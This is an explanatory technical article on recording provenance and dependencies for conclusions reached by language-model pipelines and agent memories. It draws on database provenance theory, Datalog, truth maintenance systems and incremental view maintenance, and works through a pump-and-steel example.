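# Provenance and dependency tracking for conclusions drawn by language-model pipelines

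## What does it mean to record where a conclusion came from?

Provenance tracking means keeping a record of the inputs and steps that produced each conclusion a computer system reaches. Database researchers and the builders of early expert systems worked out much of the theory decades ago. Provenance tracking has since become a practical concern for systems built around language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems read documents, draw conclusions, store them and later reason from them.

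The need for a record becomes clear when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a company's system has stored several hundred conclusions from its documents, and one document is then corrected. Someone has to work out which conclusions no longer hold. The correction is little help because it doesn't list the conclusions drawn from that document.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from a simulated history of conversations with an agent, a language model that can call tools and act for a user. In the first session, the agent checked a software library, a model that the library uses, and the cryptographic key that signs the model. All three passed, and the agent stored the verdicts in memory. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentioned an advisory revoking the key. Six sessions after that, the user asked the agent to publish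 the library, and an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts did so without checking again. Each record in that memory had been true when it was written, but nothing in the request, the stored verdict or the advisory linked the library to the key.

### The basic terms

A *pipeline* is a sequence of steps that turns inputs into conclusions, with a language model performing some of the steps. An *observation* is an input from outside the pipeline, such as a document, a tool result or a user's statement. A *derived result*, or conclusion, is anything the pipeline infers rather than observes. A *rule* is whatever permits a step from inputs to a conclusion. It can be a logical rule, an ordinary program or a prompt, which is a written instruction to a language model.

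*Provenance* is the record of which observations and rules produced a derived result, and through which steps. *PROV-DM* (2013), a model from the web standards body W3C for exchanging such records between systems, uses a broader sense that includes the people and institutions involved in producing or delivering a thing. The narrower sense is enough for most questions about a pipeline, but asking who approved a rule requires the broader one. A *dependency graph* links each derived result to the items it depends on.

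*Invalidation* means marking a derived result as no longer established because something it rests on has changed. *Repair* means producing the correct new result afterwards. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants' memories, shows why the two need separate names. In its example, an assistant's memory lists Ana, Ben and Chloé as a person's important contacts. A language model derived this list from calendar entries, using the person's own definition of an important contact as someone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. When a meeting is removed from the calendar, one memory system may fail to detect that the list is affected, while another may detect it, ask the model for a new list, and store a wrong one. A test that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish these failures. The list can also become wrong if the person changes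 the definition of "important", even when the calendar stays the same. A record that included the calendar entries but not the definition would not show that this change affects the list.

Invalidation here differs from invalidation in the W3C web standard, where it means the start of an item's destruction or expiry, as when a painting burns or a special offer runs out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, adapts the term so that the stored item persists and only its standing changes. Invalidating a conclusion leaves its status open until it is checked again, and does not make it false. For example, the library with the revoked key may pass again under a new key.

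### A pump and its steel

A simplified example of a manufacturer's records shows how the terms fit together. A pipeline has four observations. A lab report (o1) and a supplier certificate (o2) both state that steel batch 7 passed its tests. A parts list (o3) states that pump P contains steel from batch 7. A memo (o4) gives delivery dates and is unrelated to the steel.

Under rule r1, a batch is sound if a lab report shows it passed. Rule r2 allows the same conclusion from a supplier certificate. Under rule r3, a pump is acceptable if the steel in it is sound. The pipeline has concluded that batch 7 is sound (c1) and that pump P is acceptable (c2).

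| Item | Content | Rests on | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Lab report: batch 7 passed | outside source | none |
| o2 | Supplier certificate: batch 7 passed | outside source | none |
| o3 | Parts list: pump P contains batch 7 | outside source | none |
| o4 | Memo about delivery dates | outside source | none |
| c1 | Batch 7 is sound | o1 | r1 |
| c1 | Batch 7 is sound | o2 | r2 |
| c2 | Pump P is acceptable | c1 and o3 together | r3 |

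Conclusion c1 has two rows because the pipeline can reach it in two separate ways. The single row for c2 lists two items because r3 needs both.

**Why do we believe c2?** Reading the table upwards gives the explanation. The pump is acceptable because it contains batch 7 and batch 7 is sound. The laboratory and the supplier both say the batch is sound, and either statement is enough on its own. So c2 has two complete sets of grounds: o1 with o3, and o2 with o3. The memo appears in neither set. Databases have an algebra for writing such combinations.

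If the laboratory withdraws o1 but the certificate remains valid, rule r2 still yields c1 and r3 still yields c2, though both conclusions have less support. If the supplier then retracts the certificate too, c1 has no support left and must be withdrawn, along with c2, which depends on it. An error in the parts list would undermine c2 but not c1, because the steel would be as sound as before and only its presence in the pump would be in doubt.

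This reasoning needs more than arrows between items. A plain graph can show arrows from c1 to o1 and o2, and from c2 to c1 and o3, but not that c1 needs only one of its inputs while c2 needs both. Working systems handle this in opposite ways. Graphiti, an open-source graph memory built by Chalef's company, deletes a fact only when no supporting source remains. *Citation Needed*, a talk by Chalef (2026), gives the example of a patient's penicillin allergy that a model extracted from a health record, a lab report and an intake chat. If the clinic must delete the chat, the allergy stays on file because the other two sources still support it, but a contact preference that came only from the chat is deleted. Tether, the memory that Wang and colleagues designed for cases like the revoked key, withdraws a verdict as soon as anything it depends on fails.

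Each policy suits its own material, but neither would handle the pump correctly by itself. Graphiti's would keep c2 after the loss of the parts list, since c1 would still support it. Tether's would withdraw c1 after the loss of the lab report, although the certificate is enough. The record therefore has to include the rule that combined the inputs. Chalef makes a similar point about trust in sources. In Chalef's example, an allergy reported by any one of three sources should block a prescription, while a record of consent to a procedure should count only if every source behind it is verified. Graphiti reports which sources are labeled "verified" and leaves the policy to the application.

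Even a complete table can make a conclusion look better supported than it is. If the supplier copied the certificate from the lab report, o1 and o2 are one piece of evidence, and an error in the laboratory undermines both. The table still shows them as independent because it records nothing from before they entered the pipeline. W3C provides a relation for linking secondary material to its primary source, but somebody has to know of the link and enter it.

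After a correction, a text search for similar stored items can't reliably replace the graph, because items with similar wording may not depend on each other. *PACMI* (2026), a design for agent memory that stores records as a graph with typed dependency links, includes a test record that is worded much like the corrected one but does not depend on it. A system that invalidates by similarity would wrongly demote that record, while a system that follows the links leaves it active. In the pump example, a search for text like "batch 7 passed" would return the lab report for batch 8, which is unaffected, and might well miss c2, which mentions a pump but no batch.

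To check a conclusion two years later, an engineer investigating a pump failure needs the lab report and the rules as they read when the conclusion was drawn, and some assurance that nobody has edited the record since. That assurance is rare. None of the observability and provenance systems compared in the survey by Wang and colleagues is described as having signatures or any other way to detect later changes to the log, so an outside reader has to trust whoever holds it. Consumer products record even less. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page for its assistant Claude, the system logs when an organisation's owner switches memory on or off, but not the edits that individual members make to their memories.

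### Influence and support

When people say a conclusion "rests on" an input, they may mean that the input influenced the conclusion or that it supports the conclusion. These relations are easy to confuse, but an input can influence a conclusion without supporting it, or support a conclusion that the pipeline reached without using that input.

Suppose a language model performs the last step of the pump example and the software gives it all four observations, including the memo about late deliveries. The model approves the pump, but without the memo it would have asked for another inspection. The memo therefore influenced c2, even though it gives no reason to think the steel is sound. Now suppose the model read only the lab report before concluding that batch 7 is sound. The supplier's certificate played no part in that step, but it still supports the conclusion, and an engineer may rely on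 it if the laboratory retracts its report.

The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a test for each relation. To decide whether a source supports a claim, a third party reads both and judges whether the source, if true, gives enough warrant for the claim. Judges must agree in advance on how much warrant is enough, or their records will differ. The test does not depend on whether the agent opened the source, and a citation by the agent does not prove support. To decide whether an input influenced a step, one removes or alters the input, runs the step again and compares the results. This second test does not show whether the input is true. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a good record includes both facts.

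In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source *corroborative* if it supports a model's output and *contributive* if it helped to cause that output. They defined contributive sources with training data in mind. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same notion to the text a model is given when it answers, which is the case that matters for most pipelines. The difference between the two kinds of source is clearest when a model misreads something. If a lab report said that batch 7 failed and the model wrote that it passed, a search for corroborative sources might find none, because nothing in the documents supports the statement, while a search for contributive sources would lead to the misread line.

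A single document can require both kinds of link. In Worledge and colleagues' example of legal drafting, a lawyer needs corroborative sources to confirm that the draft complies with local law, and contributive sources to learn which earlier documents the model borrowed its concepts from.

W3C's provenance standard describes only how things came about. It separates what was available from what made a difference. In W3C's own example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, so the activity of painting used that paint, but the finished picture does not derive from it. The standard gives no method for establishing what made a difference. It also has no relation for support, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, because none of its relations compare what two texts say.

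Philosophers have long argued over a human version of this problem. *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the relation between a belief and a reason for which a person actually holds it. Someone can have excellent evidence for a conclusion but believe it out of wishful thinking, so having a good reason for a belief is not enough to base the belief on it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, notes that a reason can even cause a belief that is still not based on it. On the dispositional account, one of several that Bondy lists, a belief is based on a reason, roughly, if the person would revise or give up the belief on losing that reason.

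The dispositional account resembles an engineer's test of deleting an input and rerunning the step, and it has the same problem with the pump. Losing either the lab report or the certificate alone would not undermine c1, so each appears to contribute nothing, even though together they are c1's only support.

When ordinary programs apply r1, r2 and r3, influence and support largely coincide. The program consults the lab report because the rule refers to lab reports, and it ignores the memo because no rule mentions memos. When a language model receives all four documents, any of them can influence its conclusion, whether or not they support it. We need to know what influenced c2 to explain why the pipeline reached it, and what supports c2 to decide whether to keep relying on it. We can't determine either from a log of which documents the model received.

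### Why language models made the question pressing

A chat assistant that forgets everything when a conversation ends has little need for provenance, because its mistakes don't carry over into later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT came to remember more. From April 2024, the assistant saved notes mainly when a user asked it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from many conversations, and in 2026 it began replacing that process with a more capable one. Its reasons include the difficulty of keeping memories correct and up to date for hundreds of millions of users over several years. In one of its examples, a user asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, flies home, and still gets suggestions for Singapore.

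Agents that do work for people have a further reason to store conclusions. Wang and colleagues observe that much of the work memory saves such an agent is verification, such as signature checks, security scans, compliance reviews and lab tests, which are often slow or cost money. An agent that repeated every check would gain little from memory, so it reuses old verdicts and bases new ones on them. An error in an early verdict can therefore affect many later ones before anyone notices it.

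In current products, a conclusion can outlast its source. Anthropic states that when a conversation expires or a user deletes it, the memory entries Claude generated from it remain until the user removes them separately. Under the company's older memory system, deleted conversations dropped out of the summary within a day. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also says that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it. ChatGPT can show the sources behind a personalised answer, but the page says the list may not include every factor that shaped the response.

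Chalef, who sells a product in this area, argues that storing a source label beside each conclusion works well in a conventional data warehouse, where a program copies or transforms each value in a fixed way and the sources are known, but is not enough for conclusions drawn by a language model. A model may draw one fact from several documents and state it in words that appear in none of them. It may treat "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person and merge their histories. The merged entry then has to keep the source links from both, or a source will be lost without anyone noticing. Later documents may also overturn facts drawn from earlier ones. Chalef concedes that maintaining the links takes a lot of resources, especially when building the graph.

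## How do databases and logic programs record the derivation of a result?

A database query takes stored tables and returns a new one. For example, a travel website might combine a table of agencies with a table of tours to list every agency that offers a boat trip. Around 2000, database researchers began to ask which stored rows produced a given row in the answer. They proposed several kinds of record, some more detailed than others. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares the main ones.

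### Which inputs contributed, and which are enough

The *lineage* of a result is the set of all input rows that contributed to it. In the survey's travel example, the agency BayTours appears in the boat-trip list. Its lineage consists of its row in the agency table and the rows for two boat trips, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Either trip alone would have put BayTours on the list, but the lineage doesn't show this. The lineage of c2 (o1, o2 and o3) also doesn't show which inputs are alternatives.

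*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced a finer record called *why-provenance*. It is based on witnesses, where a witness is any set of inputs from which the query would still produce the result. The whole database is always a witness, and the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database, so why-provenance keeps only the sets that match an actual way of satisfying the query. For c2 these are the two sets of grounds found earlier, {o1, o3} and {o2, o3}. Adding the memo o4 to either set gives another witness, but why-provenance leaves out that larger set because no rule uses the memo.

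Why-provenance still depends on how someone wrote the rules. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that a batch is sound if it has both a lab report and a certificate. The new rule never changes a verdict, because r1 already accepts any batch with a lab report, but it adds a third set, {o1, o2}, to the why-provenance of c1. *Minimal* why-provenance removes any set that contains a smaller one. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same answers also have the same minimal why-provenance, at least for queries without negation.

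Overturning a conclusion requires removing at least one member from every minimal set. Finding the fewest members to remove is easy in the pump example but NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Where a value came from

*Where-provenance* identifies the place from which a query copied a single value in a table. A talk by the same three researchers, *Data Provenance* (2001), shows how this differs from why-provenance. A table lists Bach and Handel, both born in 1685, and Mozart, born in 1756. A query for composers born before the average year returns Bach and Handel. The year 1685 in Bach's row of the answer was copied from his row in the table. But Bach is in the answer only because Mozart's birth year raises the average to about 1709. Without Mozart, the average would be 1685, and Bach would drop out. Mozart's row therefore helps explain why Bach is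 in the answer, although nothing in the answer was copied from it.

For c2, the query copied the name "pump P" from the parts list, but the word "acceptable" came from rule r3 and so has no where-provenance. Calculated values have none either. In one of the survey's examples, a query averages boat fares of $400 and $200 and returns $300, which appears nowhere in the source. The result's lineage still includes the two fares. A summary in a language model's own words also has no where-provenance, because its wording is not copied from the source.

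Where-provenance also changes with the wording of a query. If an agency's name appears in both the agency table and the tour table, a programmer can write the query to copy it from either one. The two queries return the same answer, but the name has a different origin in each.

### Derivations as polynomials

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) proposed recording how the inputs combined, which the survey calls *how-provenance*. Each input row gets a token. The system multiplies tokens when a step needs several inputs together, and adds the resulting expressions when a result has alternative derivations.

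The original version gives tokens only to data. Orchestra, a system for sharing data between organisations, extended it by also recording the rule behind each step. With tokens for both, the pump's conclusions are:

c1 = r1·o1 + r2·o2

c2 = r3·o3·c1 = r1·r3·o1·o3 + r2·r3·o2·o3

Each term in the expression for c2 is one complete derivation. If the laboratory retracts its report, the system sets o1 to zero, which removes the first term. The second term remains, so c2 can still be derived. Setting o3 to zero removes both terms and leaves c2 with no derivation.

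In this notation, Graphiti's deletion policy amounts to adding every link and Tether's to multiplying every link, while the pump needs both operations.

Rules have tokens that can be set to zero, just as observations do. If the company stops accepting supplier certificates, r2 becomes zero and c2 depends on the lab report alone. If it abandons r3, c2 can no longer be derived. A prompt to a language model needs a token too, and an edited prompt is a new rule with a new token. Setting the old token to zero shows which conclusions lose support, but someone has to run the new prompt to learn what it produces.

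The arithmetic works because the tokens obey the laws of a *commutative semiring*, a set of values with addition, multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1. The order and grouping of values do not affect a sum or a product. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. Subtraction and division are not required. Green and colleagues proved that the usual rules for rearranging database queries hold for tagged data exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring.

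The whole numbers are one example of a semiring, but other semirings use different operations as "addition" and "multiplication". *The Role of Semirings in Incremental View Maintenance* (Chmielewski, Draghici and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen. One multiplies the values along each path and takes the largest result, which gives the confidence of the best derivation. Another adds the values along each path and takes the smallest total, which can give the least work needed to re-check a conclusion.

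For the pump, suppose the lab report has confidence 0.9, the certificate 0.6 and everything else 1. Suppose also that re-checking the lab report costs $20, the certificate $50 and the parts list $5, while the rules cost nothing to check. The same polynomial then answers four questions:

| Question about c2 | Inputs used together | Alternatives | All inputs | Without o1 | Without o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
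| Does it still have support? | and | or | yes | yes | no |
| How many derivations does it have? | multiply | add | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How confident is the best derivation? | multiply | take the larger | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| What is the cheapest re-check? | add | take the smaller | $25 | $55 | impossible |

A system can therefore store the polynomial once and choose later which values to evaluate it on. Green and colleagues proved that this evaluation always gives the same answer as running the query on those values from the start.

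They also give an example that lineage can't handle. Two rows of an answer both have the lineage {r, s}, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The first row has three derivations: two use r twice, and one uses r and s together. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first row loses all its support, while the second keeps two derivations that use only s. (Their paper uses the name "why-provenance" for what the later survey calls lineage.)

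The probability that the conclusion is true can differ from the confidence of its best derivation. If the lab report and the certificate are independent, the chance that at least one of them is right is 0.96, whereas the best derivation has a confidence of 0.9. A system also has to account for inputs that the terms share. If the parts list has only a 0.5 chance of being right, the two terms have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30. Treating them as independent gives 0.615, but both need the same parts list, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. Trio, a database for uncertain data, keeps the full formula for each result to avoid this mistake.

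### Storing the record

Multiplied-out polynomials quickly become too large to manage. A chain of 20 steps with two alternatives at each step has more than a million derivations. Twenty short equations hold the same information if each refers to the previous result, as c2 = r3·o3·c1 does. Orchestra stores its provenance as such a graph, with about 30% overhead, according to a talk by Tannen that Gatterbauer reproduces in the course slides *Principles of scalable data management*.

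Some systems avoid this overhead by storing no lineage and reconstructing it on request. WHIPS, a data warehouse system, writes a reverse query, which for the BayTours entry searches the original tables again for boat trips by an agency with that name and phone number. This works only while the source tables still exist and if it is known exactly what the original query did. A record made at the time of the query doesn't need the source tables. Nobody can write a reverse query for a prompt to a language model, so a pipeline has to keep a record as it runs or test the step afterwards.

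### Datalog and derivation trees

The pump's rules are easy to write in *Datalog*, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any item:

```
sound(B)      :- lab_passed(B).
sound(B)      :- certified(B).
acceptable(P) :- contains(P, B), sound(B).
```

A Datalog system applies its rules to the known facts, adds any new facts that follow, and repeats until there are no more to add. Krötzsch explains in *Modern Datalog* that this process always ends after finitely many steps and produces the same facts regardless of the order in which the system applies the rules.

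A *derivation tree* shows one way of reaching a fact. The conclusion is at the top, the observations are at the bottom, and each derived fact is directly above the facts that a rule used to produce it. Conclusion c2 has two trees. Both have o3 and c1 directly below c2, but one has o1 below c1 and the other has o2. The system gets the polynomial by multiplying the tokens in each tree and adding the products.

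This is simple until a rule can feed its own conclusions back into itself. Suppose rule r4 accepts a batch if it came from the same melt as a sound batch, and a new observation, o5, states that batches 7 and 9 came from one melt. Batch 9 has no test of its own, so the conclusion that it is sound (c3) depends on c1. But r4 works in both directions, so batch 9 now supports batch 7 as well:

c1 = r1·o1 + r2·o2 + r4·o5·c3

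c3 = r4·o5·c1

The lab report shows that batch 7 is sound. Batch 7's soundness also follows from batch 9's, which in turn follows from batch 7's. A derivation can go around this loop any number of times before ending at the lab report, and each trip makes a taller derivation tree, so c1 has infinitely many derivations. The Datalog program still stops because it has only two facts about soundness to find and doesn't add a fact twice.

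Green and colleagues store the equations instead of the trees. To solve them, a system starts with every derived result at zero and applies the equations repeatedly. The best confidence for c1 settles at 0.9, because going around the loop can't improve it. The number of derivations grows without limit, so the count must allow infinity as a value. Green and colleagues also give a procedure that decides whether a result has finitely many derivations, and another that counts the derivations that use a particular combination of inputs. For a yes-or-no question, the system can ignore any derivation that only adds inputs to one it has already found. That leaves a finite polynomial even when the rules contain loops.

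Starting from zero prevents conclusions from supporting themselves. If the company loses both the lab report and the certificate, c1 and c3 stay at zero and the system withdraws both. A simpler check that kept every conclusion with a remaining supporter would keep both conclusions, because each supports the other. Any method for updating results after a deletion has to avoid this error.

### Conclusions that depend on something being absent

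Under the rules so far, a new document may add a derivation but can't remove one, so existing conclusions still hold. Real rules often lack this property. Suppose the manufacturer replaces r3 with r5, which accepts a pump if its steel is sound and no recall notice lists it. A new recall notice can now overturn c2 even if the documents used to derive c2 haven't changed.

Even r3 has a problem of this sort. If a pump contains steel from two batches, the Datalog version accepts the pump if either batch is sound. To require all the steel to be sound, the rule needs a condition that the pump contains no batch that has not been found sound. Datalog systems usually handle such rules in layers, finishing working out which batches are sound before they apply a rule that depends on which ones are not. The answer is then well defined, but recording its provenance is harder.

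A witness is meant to be a set of inputs that is enough for the result. With r5, the lab report and the parts list are enough only if nobody adds a recall notice, so adding an input can remove support for the conclusion. The polynomials fail for a related reason, because they have no operation for removing support. Green and colleagues left negation to future work and suggested it would need something like subtraction. Two years later, Cheney and colleagues still saw no obvious way to extend why- and how-provenance to negation while keeping their useful properties.

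Definitions of lineage disagree for queries that subtract one table from another. Suppose a query removes recalled pumps from a list of approved pumps, and the recall list names 500 pumps but not pump P. The lineage of pump P includes all 500 recall entries under the definition used in WHIPS, and none of them under Trio's. The result depends on the recall list having no entry for pump P, but neither definition records that. If the recall list is empty, c2 looks independent of recalls under both definitions, although the next recall notice could overturn it.

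This is why a dependency set has to include inputs that did not exist when the step ran. One practical solution is to give the absence its own token. Let n stand for "no recall notice lists pump P". Then:

c2 = r5·o3·n·(r1·o1 + r2·o2)

When a notice for pump P arrives, the system sets n to zero and withdraws c2. It needs tokens only for the absences that a rule checked. But the software has to log the failed search for a notice as carefully as it logs the documents it found.

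### Why did the pipeline not reach a conclusion?

An engineer may also want to know why pump Q is missing from the list of acceptable pumps. If a recall notice excluded it, the explanation can cite the notice, which is an ordinary observation. If no rule ever produced the conclusion that Q is acceptable, that conclusion's polynomial is zero, which does not show what was missing.

Explaining why a result was not derived requires working backwards through the rules. Suppose a pipeline did not accept pump Q, which the parts list says contains steel from batch 12, and there is no lab report or certificate for that batch. Either document would have let the pipeline accept the pump, so the explanation should include both. A parts list that showed batch 7 in pump Q would have had the same effect, and the rules do not distinguish between these three changes. An engineer would probably accept a missing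 test as an explanation but reject a rewritten parts list, so a system that produces such explanations needs a specification of which inputs can vary.

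## When an input changes, how does a system decide what to withdraw and recompute?

Running every step again after each change gives correct results if the steps are deterministic, but most of the work repeats what the pipeline has already done. When the laboratory withdraws its report on batch 7, verdicts on pumps that contain other steel can't change, so they don't need to be derived again. Early artificial-intelligence programs, databases and software build tools all have methods for finding what a change affects. Some keep detailed records in advance, while others keep almost none and do more work after the change.

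### Truth maintenance

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that runs alongside a reasoning program and records the reasons for its conclusions. The reasoning program reports each inference as a *justification*, which links a conclusion to the items that produced it. The truth maintenance system treats these items as bare symbols and never examines their content (de Kleer, 1986, *An Assumption-based TMS*). It labels an item *in* if the item has a valid justification and *out* if it has none, though an *out* item, like an invalidated one, may still be true.

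In the pump example, c1 has one justification from the lab report and another from the certificate. The system picks one as the current support, say the lab report. If the laboratory withdraws the report, o1 goes out and the system looks for other support for c1. The certificate is still in, so c1 stays in and c2 keeps its label. If the supplier then withdraws the certificate, c1 has no valid justification left, so c1 goes out and then c2 does too. The system keeps the justifications, so if the supplier reinstates the certificate, it can label both conclusions *in* again without the reasoning program repeating either inference.

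A justification can also list items that must be out. Rule r5 accepts a pump only if no recall notice lists it, so its justification for c2 requires that o3 and c1 be in and that "a recall notice lists pump P" be out. When a notice listing pump P arrives, c2 goes out.

However, the conclusion of such a rule can stop the rule from applying. Suppose a rule schedules an inspection of any pump that has no inspection scheduled. While the inspection is labelled out, the rule applies and changes the label to in. The rule then no longer applies, so the label changes back to out. No labelling is stable, and a system that fails to detect the loop will relabel forever. De Kleer notes that detecting these loops takes a lot of computation.

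The records act as a cache, so they can save a lot of work when each step requires heavy computation. De Kleer gives a small puzzle with three two-way choices, in which each option leads to a heavy calculation. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations, ordinary backtracking takes 14, and reusing earlier results takes at most six, one for each option.

Truth maintenance only determines which of the conclusions the reasoning program has already drawn are currently supported. If the laboratory replaces its report with one that gives a different grade of steel, the reasoning program has to work out what follows from the new grade.

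### Labelling conclusions with sets of assumptions

De Kleer's own system, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. If we treat the observations as assumptions and take the rules as fixed, the labels are:

| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| c1: batch 7 is sound | {o1}, {o2} |
| c2: pump P is acceptable | {o1, o3}, {o2, o3} |

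The system builds these labels from the justifications. For c2, it combines {o3} with each set in the label of c1. It then discards any set that contains another set in the same label, and any set it has found contradictory. The finished label must be *sound*, meaning that the conclusion follows from every set in it, and *complete*, meaning that every consistent set of assumptions that yields the conclusion contains one of the listed sets. For the pump, the labels are the same as minimal why-provenance.

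To check whether c2 still holds after a withdrawal, the system looks for a set in c2's label that the remaining observations contain. Without the lab report, the remaining observations are {o2, o3, o4}, which contain {o2, o3}, so c2 still holds. If the certificate is also withdrawn, only {o3, o4} remain, and c2 fails. The labels don't change, so an engineer can test what would happen if the certificate were a forgery while the pipeline continues to rely on it. Doyle's system holds only one state at a time, and de Kleer complains that it has no efficient way to switch to another state and back.

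The labels also limit the effect of contradictions. Suppose a second laboratory reports that batch 7 failed its tests (o6). The system records {o1, o6} as contradictory and removes every set that includes both. Conclusions that need only one of the two reports are unaffected, and the reasoning program can keep deriving the consequences of each report.

The disadvantage is that labels can grow as large as multiplied-out polynomials, because they list each sufficient set separately. De Kleer recommends the method for problems where a program has to explore many of the possible solutions, and says it requires extra work when one solution is enough.

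Neither system determines which laboratory to trust. The best-known theory of that choice is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example. We believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that they are compatriots. We then learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil, so we have to give up one of our beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM sets conditions that a rational choice should meet, and it requires a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant we are to give them up. It offers little guidance on how to produce that ranking, and exact revision is intractable in the worst case. Once someone has decided to reject a document, the dependency graph shows which conclusions to withdraw with it.

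### Counting derivations

Databases have a similar problem with *materialised views*, which are query results stored to avoid rerunning the query. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presented an algorithm that stores the number of alternative derivations with each result. The system lowers the count when a derivation fails and deletes the result when the count reaches zero.

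For the pump, the system only needs to count the last step of each derivation. Conclusion c1 starts with a count of two, one from r1 and one from r2, and c2 starts with a count of one, from r3. Deleting the lab report lowers c1's count to one. Since c1 is still present, the system doesn't need to check c2. Deleting the certificate lowers c1's count to zero, so the system deletes c1, which lowers c2's count to zero too.

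Counting goes wrong when conclusions support each other. Suppose an engineer adds rule r6, under which a batch is sound if an acceptable pump contains it. The engineer might want old approvals to vouch for steel whose test records are missing. Now c2 and o3 together yield c1, while c1 and o3 together yield c2:

| Event | Count for c1 | Count for c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 (r1, r2, r6) | 1 (r3) |
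| Lab report deleted | 2 (r2, r6) | 1 (r3) |
| Certificate deleted | 1 (r6) | 1 (r3) |

Both conclusions survive, although the pipeline no longer has any evidence that the steel passed a test. *Modular materialisation of Datalog programs* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2022) reports that an early extension of counting to recursive rules had this fault. A later method fixes it by keeping a separate count for each round of rule application. Conclusion c1 first appears in round one and c2 in round two, so c2 can support c1 only from round three. Each round relies on results from earlier rounds, so when the round-one evidence disappears, every conclusion that depended on it disappears too.

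Truth maintenance systems avoid the problem in other ways. Doyle's system forbids circular support. In de Kleer's system, r6 would add {o1, o3} and {o2, o3} to the label of c1, but the system discards these sets because they contain {o1} and {o2}, respectively.

### Deleting and re-deriving

Gupta and colleagues also proposed *delete-and-rederive*, which handles recursive rules without storing any counts. It first deletes everything that follows from the deleted input, including results that may have other support. It then restores any deleted results that the remaining data can still produce.

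If the manufacturer loses both the lab report and the certificate, the algorithm deletes c1 and c2, then tries to derive c1 again. Rules r1 and r2 fail because the documents are missing, and r6 fails because it requires an acceptable pump and c2 has been deleted. Both conclusions correctly stay deleted.

If only the lab report is deleted, the algorithm still deletes both conclusions. It then restores c1 from the certificate, and c2 from c1 and the parts list. The result is again correct, but all the work was unnecessary. In a large database, deleting one fact may temporarily remove thousands of results that have other support.

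Newer algorithms reduce this waste by looking for alternative support before they delete anything. One that Hu and colleagues describe also counts the derivations from non-recursive rules, which for c1 are those by r1 and r2. If the lab report is lost, the count is still one, so the algorithm keeps c1 without further checks. If both documents are lost, the count is zero, and the algorithm has to search for other support.

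Updates can be slow when rules derive the same conclusions in many ways. Under the same-melt rule from the previous section, a database that records that batches 1 and 2 share a melt, and that 2 and 3 do, can derive that 1 and 3 do as well. For 1,000 batches from one melt, there are a million pairs, but the rules can produce them in about a billion ways. A specialized procedure can find the group of connected batches once and list the pairs directly. In several cases tested by Hu and colleagues, such procedures cut update time from hours to a few seconds. They save time by not enumerating every derivation, so they don't produce a full list of alternative explanations as they run.

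### Incremental updates in production databases

Commercial systems now apply these ideas at a large scale. Datalog systems such as RDFox store derived facts and update them when the data change. *Enzyme* (Yadav, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the engine that updates materialised views at the data company Databricks. The engine runs in thousands of large pipelines and saves billions of processor-seconds a day.

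Enzyme represents each change as a set of rows to add or remove, and a correction is a removal followed by an addition. It then works out the change to the result from the changes to the inputs. Rule r3, for instance, matches a parts list L with a list R of sound batches. If ⋈ stands for matching, Δ for a change and L′ for the new parts list, the change to the list of acceptable pumps is:

Δ(L ⋈ R) = (ΔL ⋈ R) + (L′ ⋈ ΔR)

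Suppose pump P disappears from the parts list and, in the same update, batch 7 is no longer judged sound. The first term matches the removed parts-list row with the old list of sound batches, which removes pump P from the result. The second term matches the loss of batch 7 with the new parts list, which no longer contains pump P, so it adds nothing. The formula uses the old version of one table and the new version of the other to avoid removing the same result twice.

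To update some results, a system must store extra information. If a view contains only an average boat fare of $300, the system can't update it when an operator cancels a $400 trip. Yadav and colleagues therefore store the sum and the count. With a sum of $600 from two trips, the cancellation leaves a sum of $200 from one trip, so the new average is $200.

If most of the input has changed, rerunning the whole query may take less time than updating the result incrementally, so Enzyme estimates how much work each would take and chooses between them. It also has to detect changes to the query itself, because missing one will make the stored result wrong, and reporting one that didn't happen may cause it to recompute a very large table unnecessarily.

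Views refresh on a schedule or after a trigger, so they can lag behind their sources. Two views that don't depend on each other may also reflect different versions of the same source. A person who compares them could find a contradiction that disappears at the next refresh.

### Build systems and early cutoff

Programmers use *build systems* to turn source files into finished software. A build system runs a series of tasks, such as compiling a file, and tries to repeat only those that a change affects. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2018), in *Build Systems à la Carte*, compared several of them and argued that a spreadsheet program such as Excel belongs in the same family, with cells in place of files and formulas in place of tasks. The systems differ in what they store between runs:

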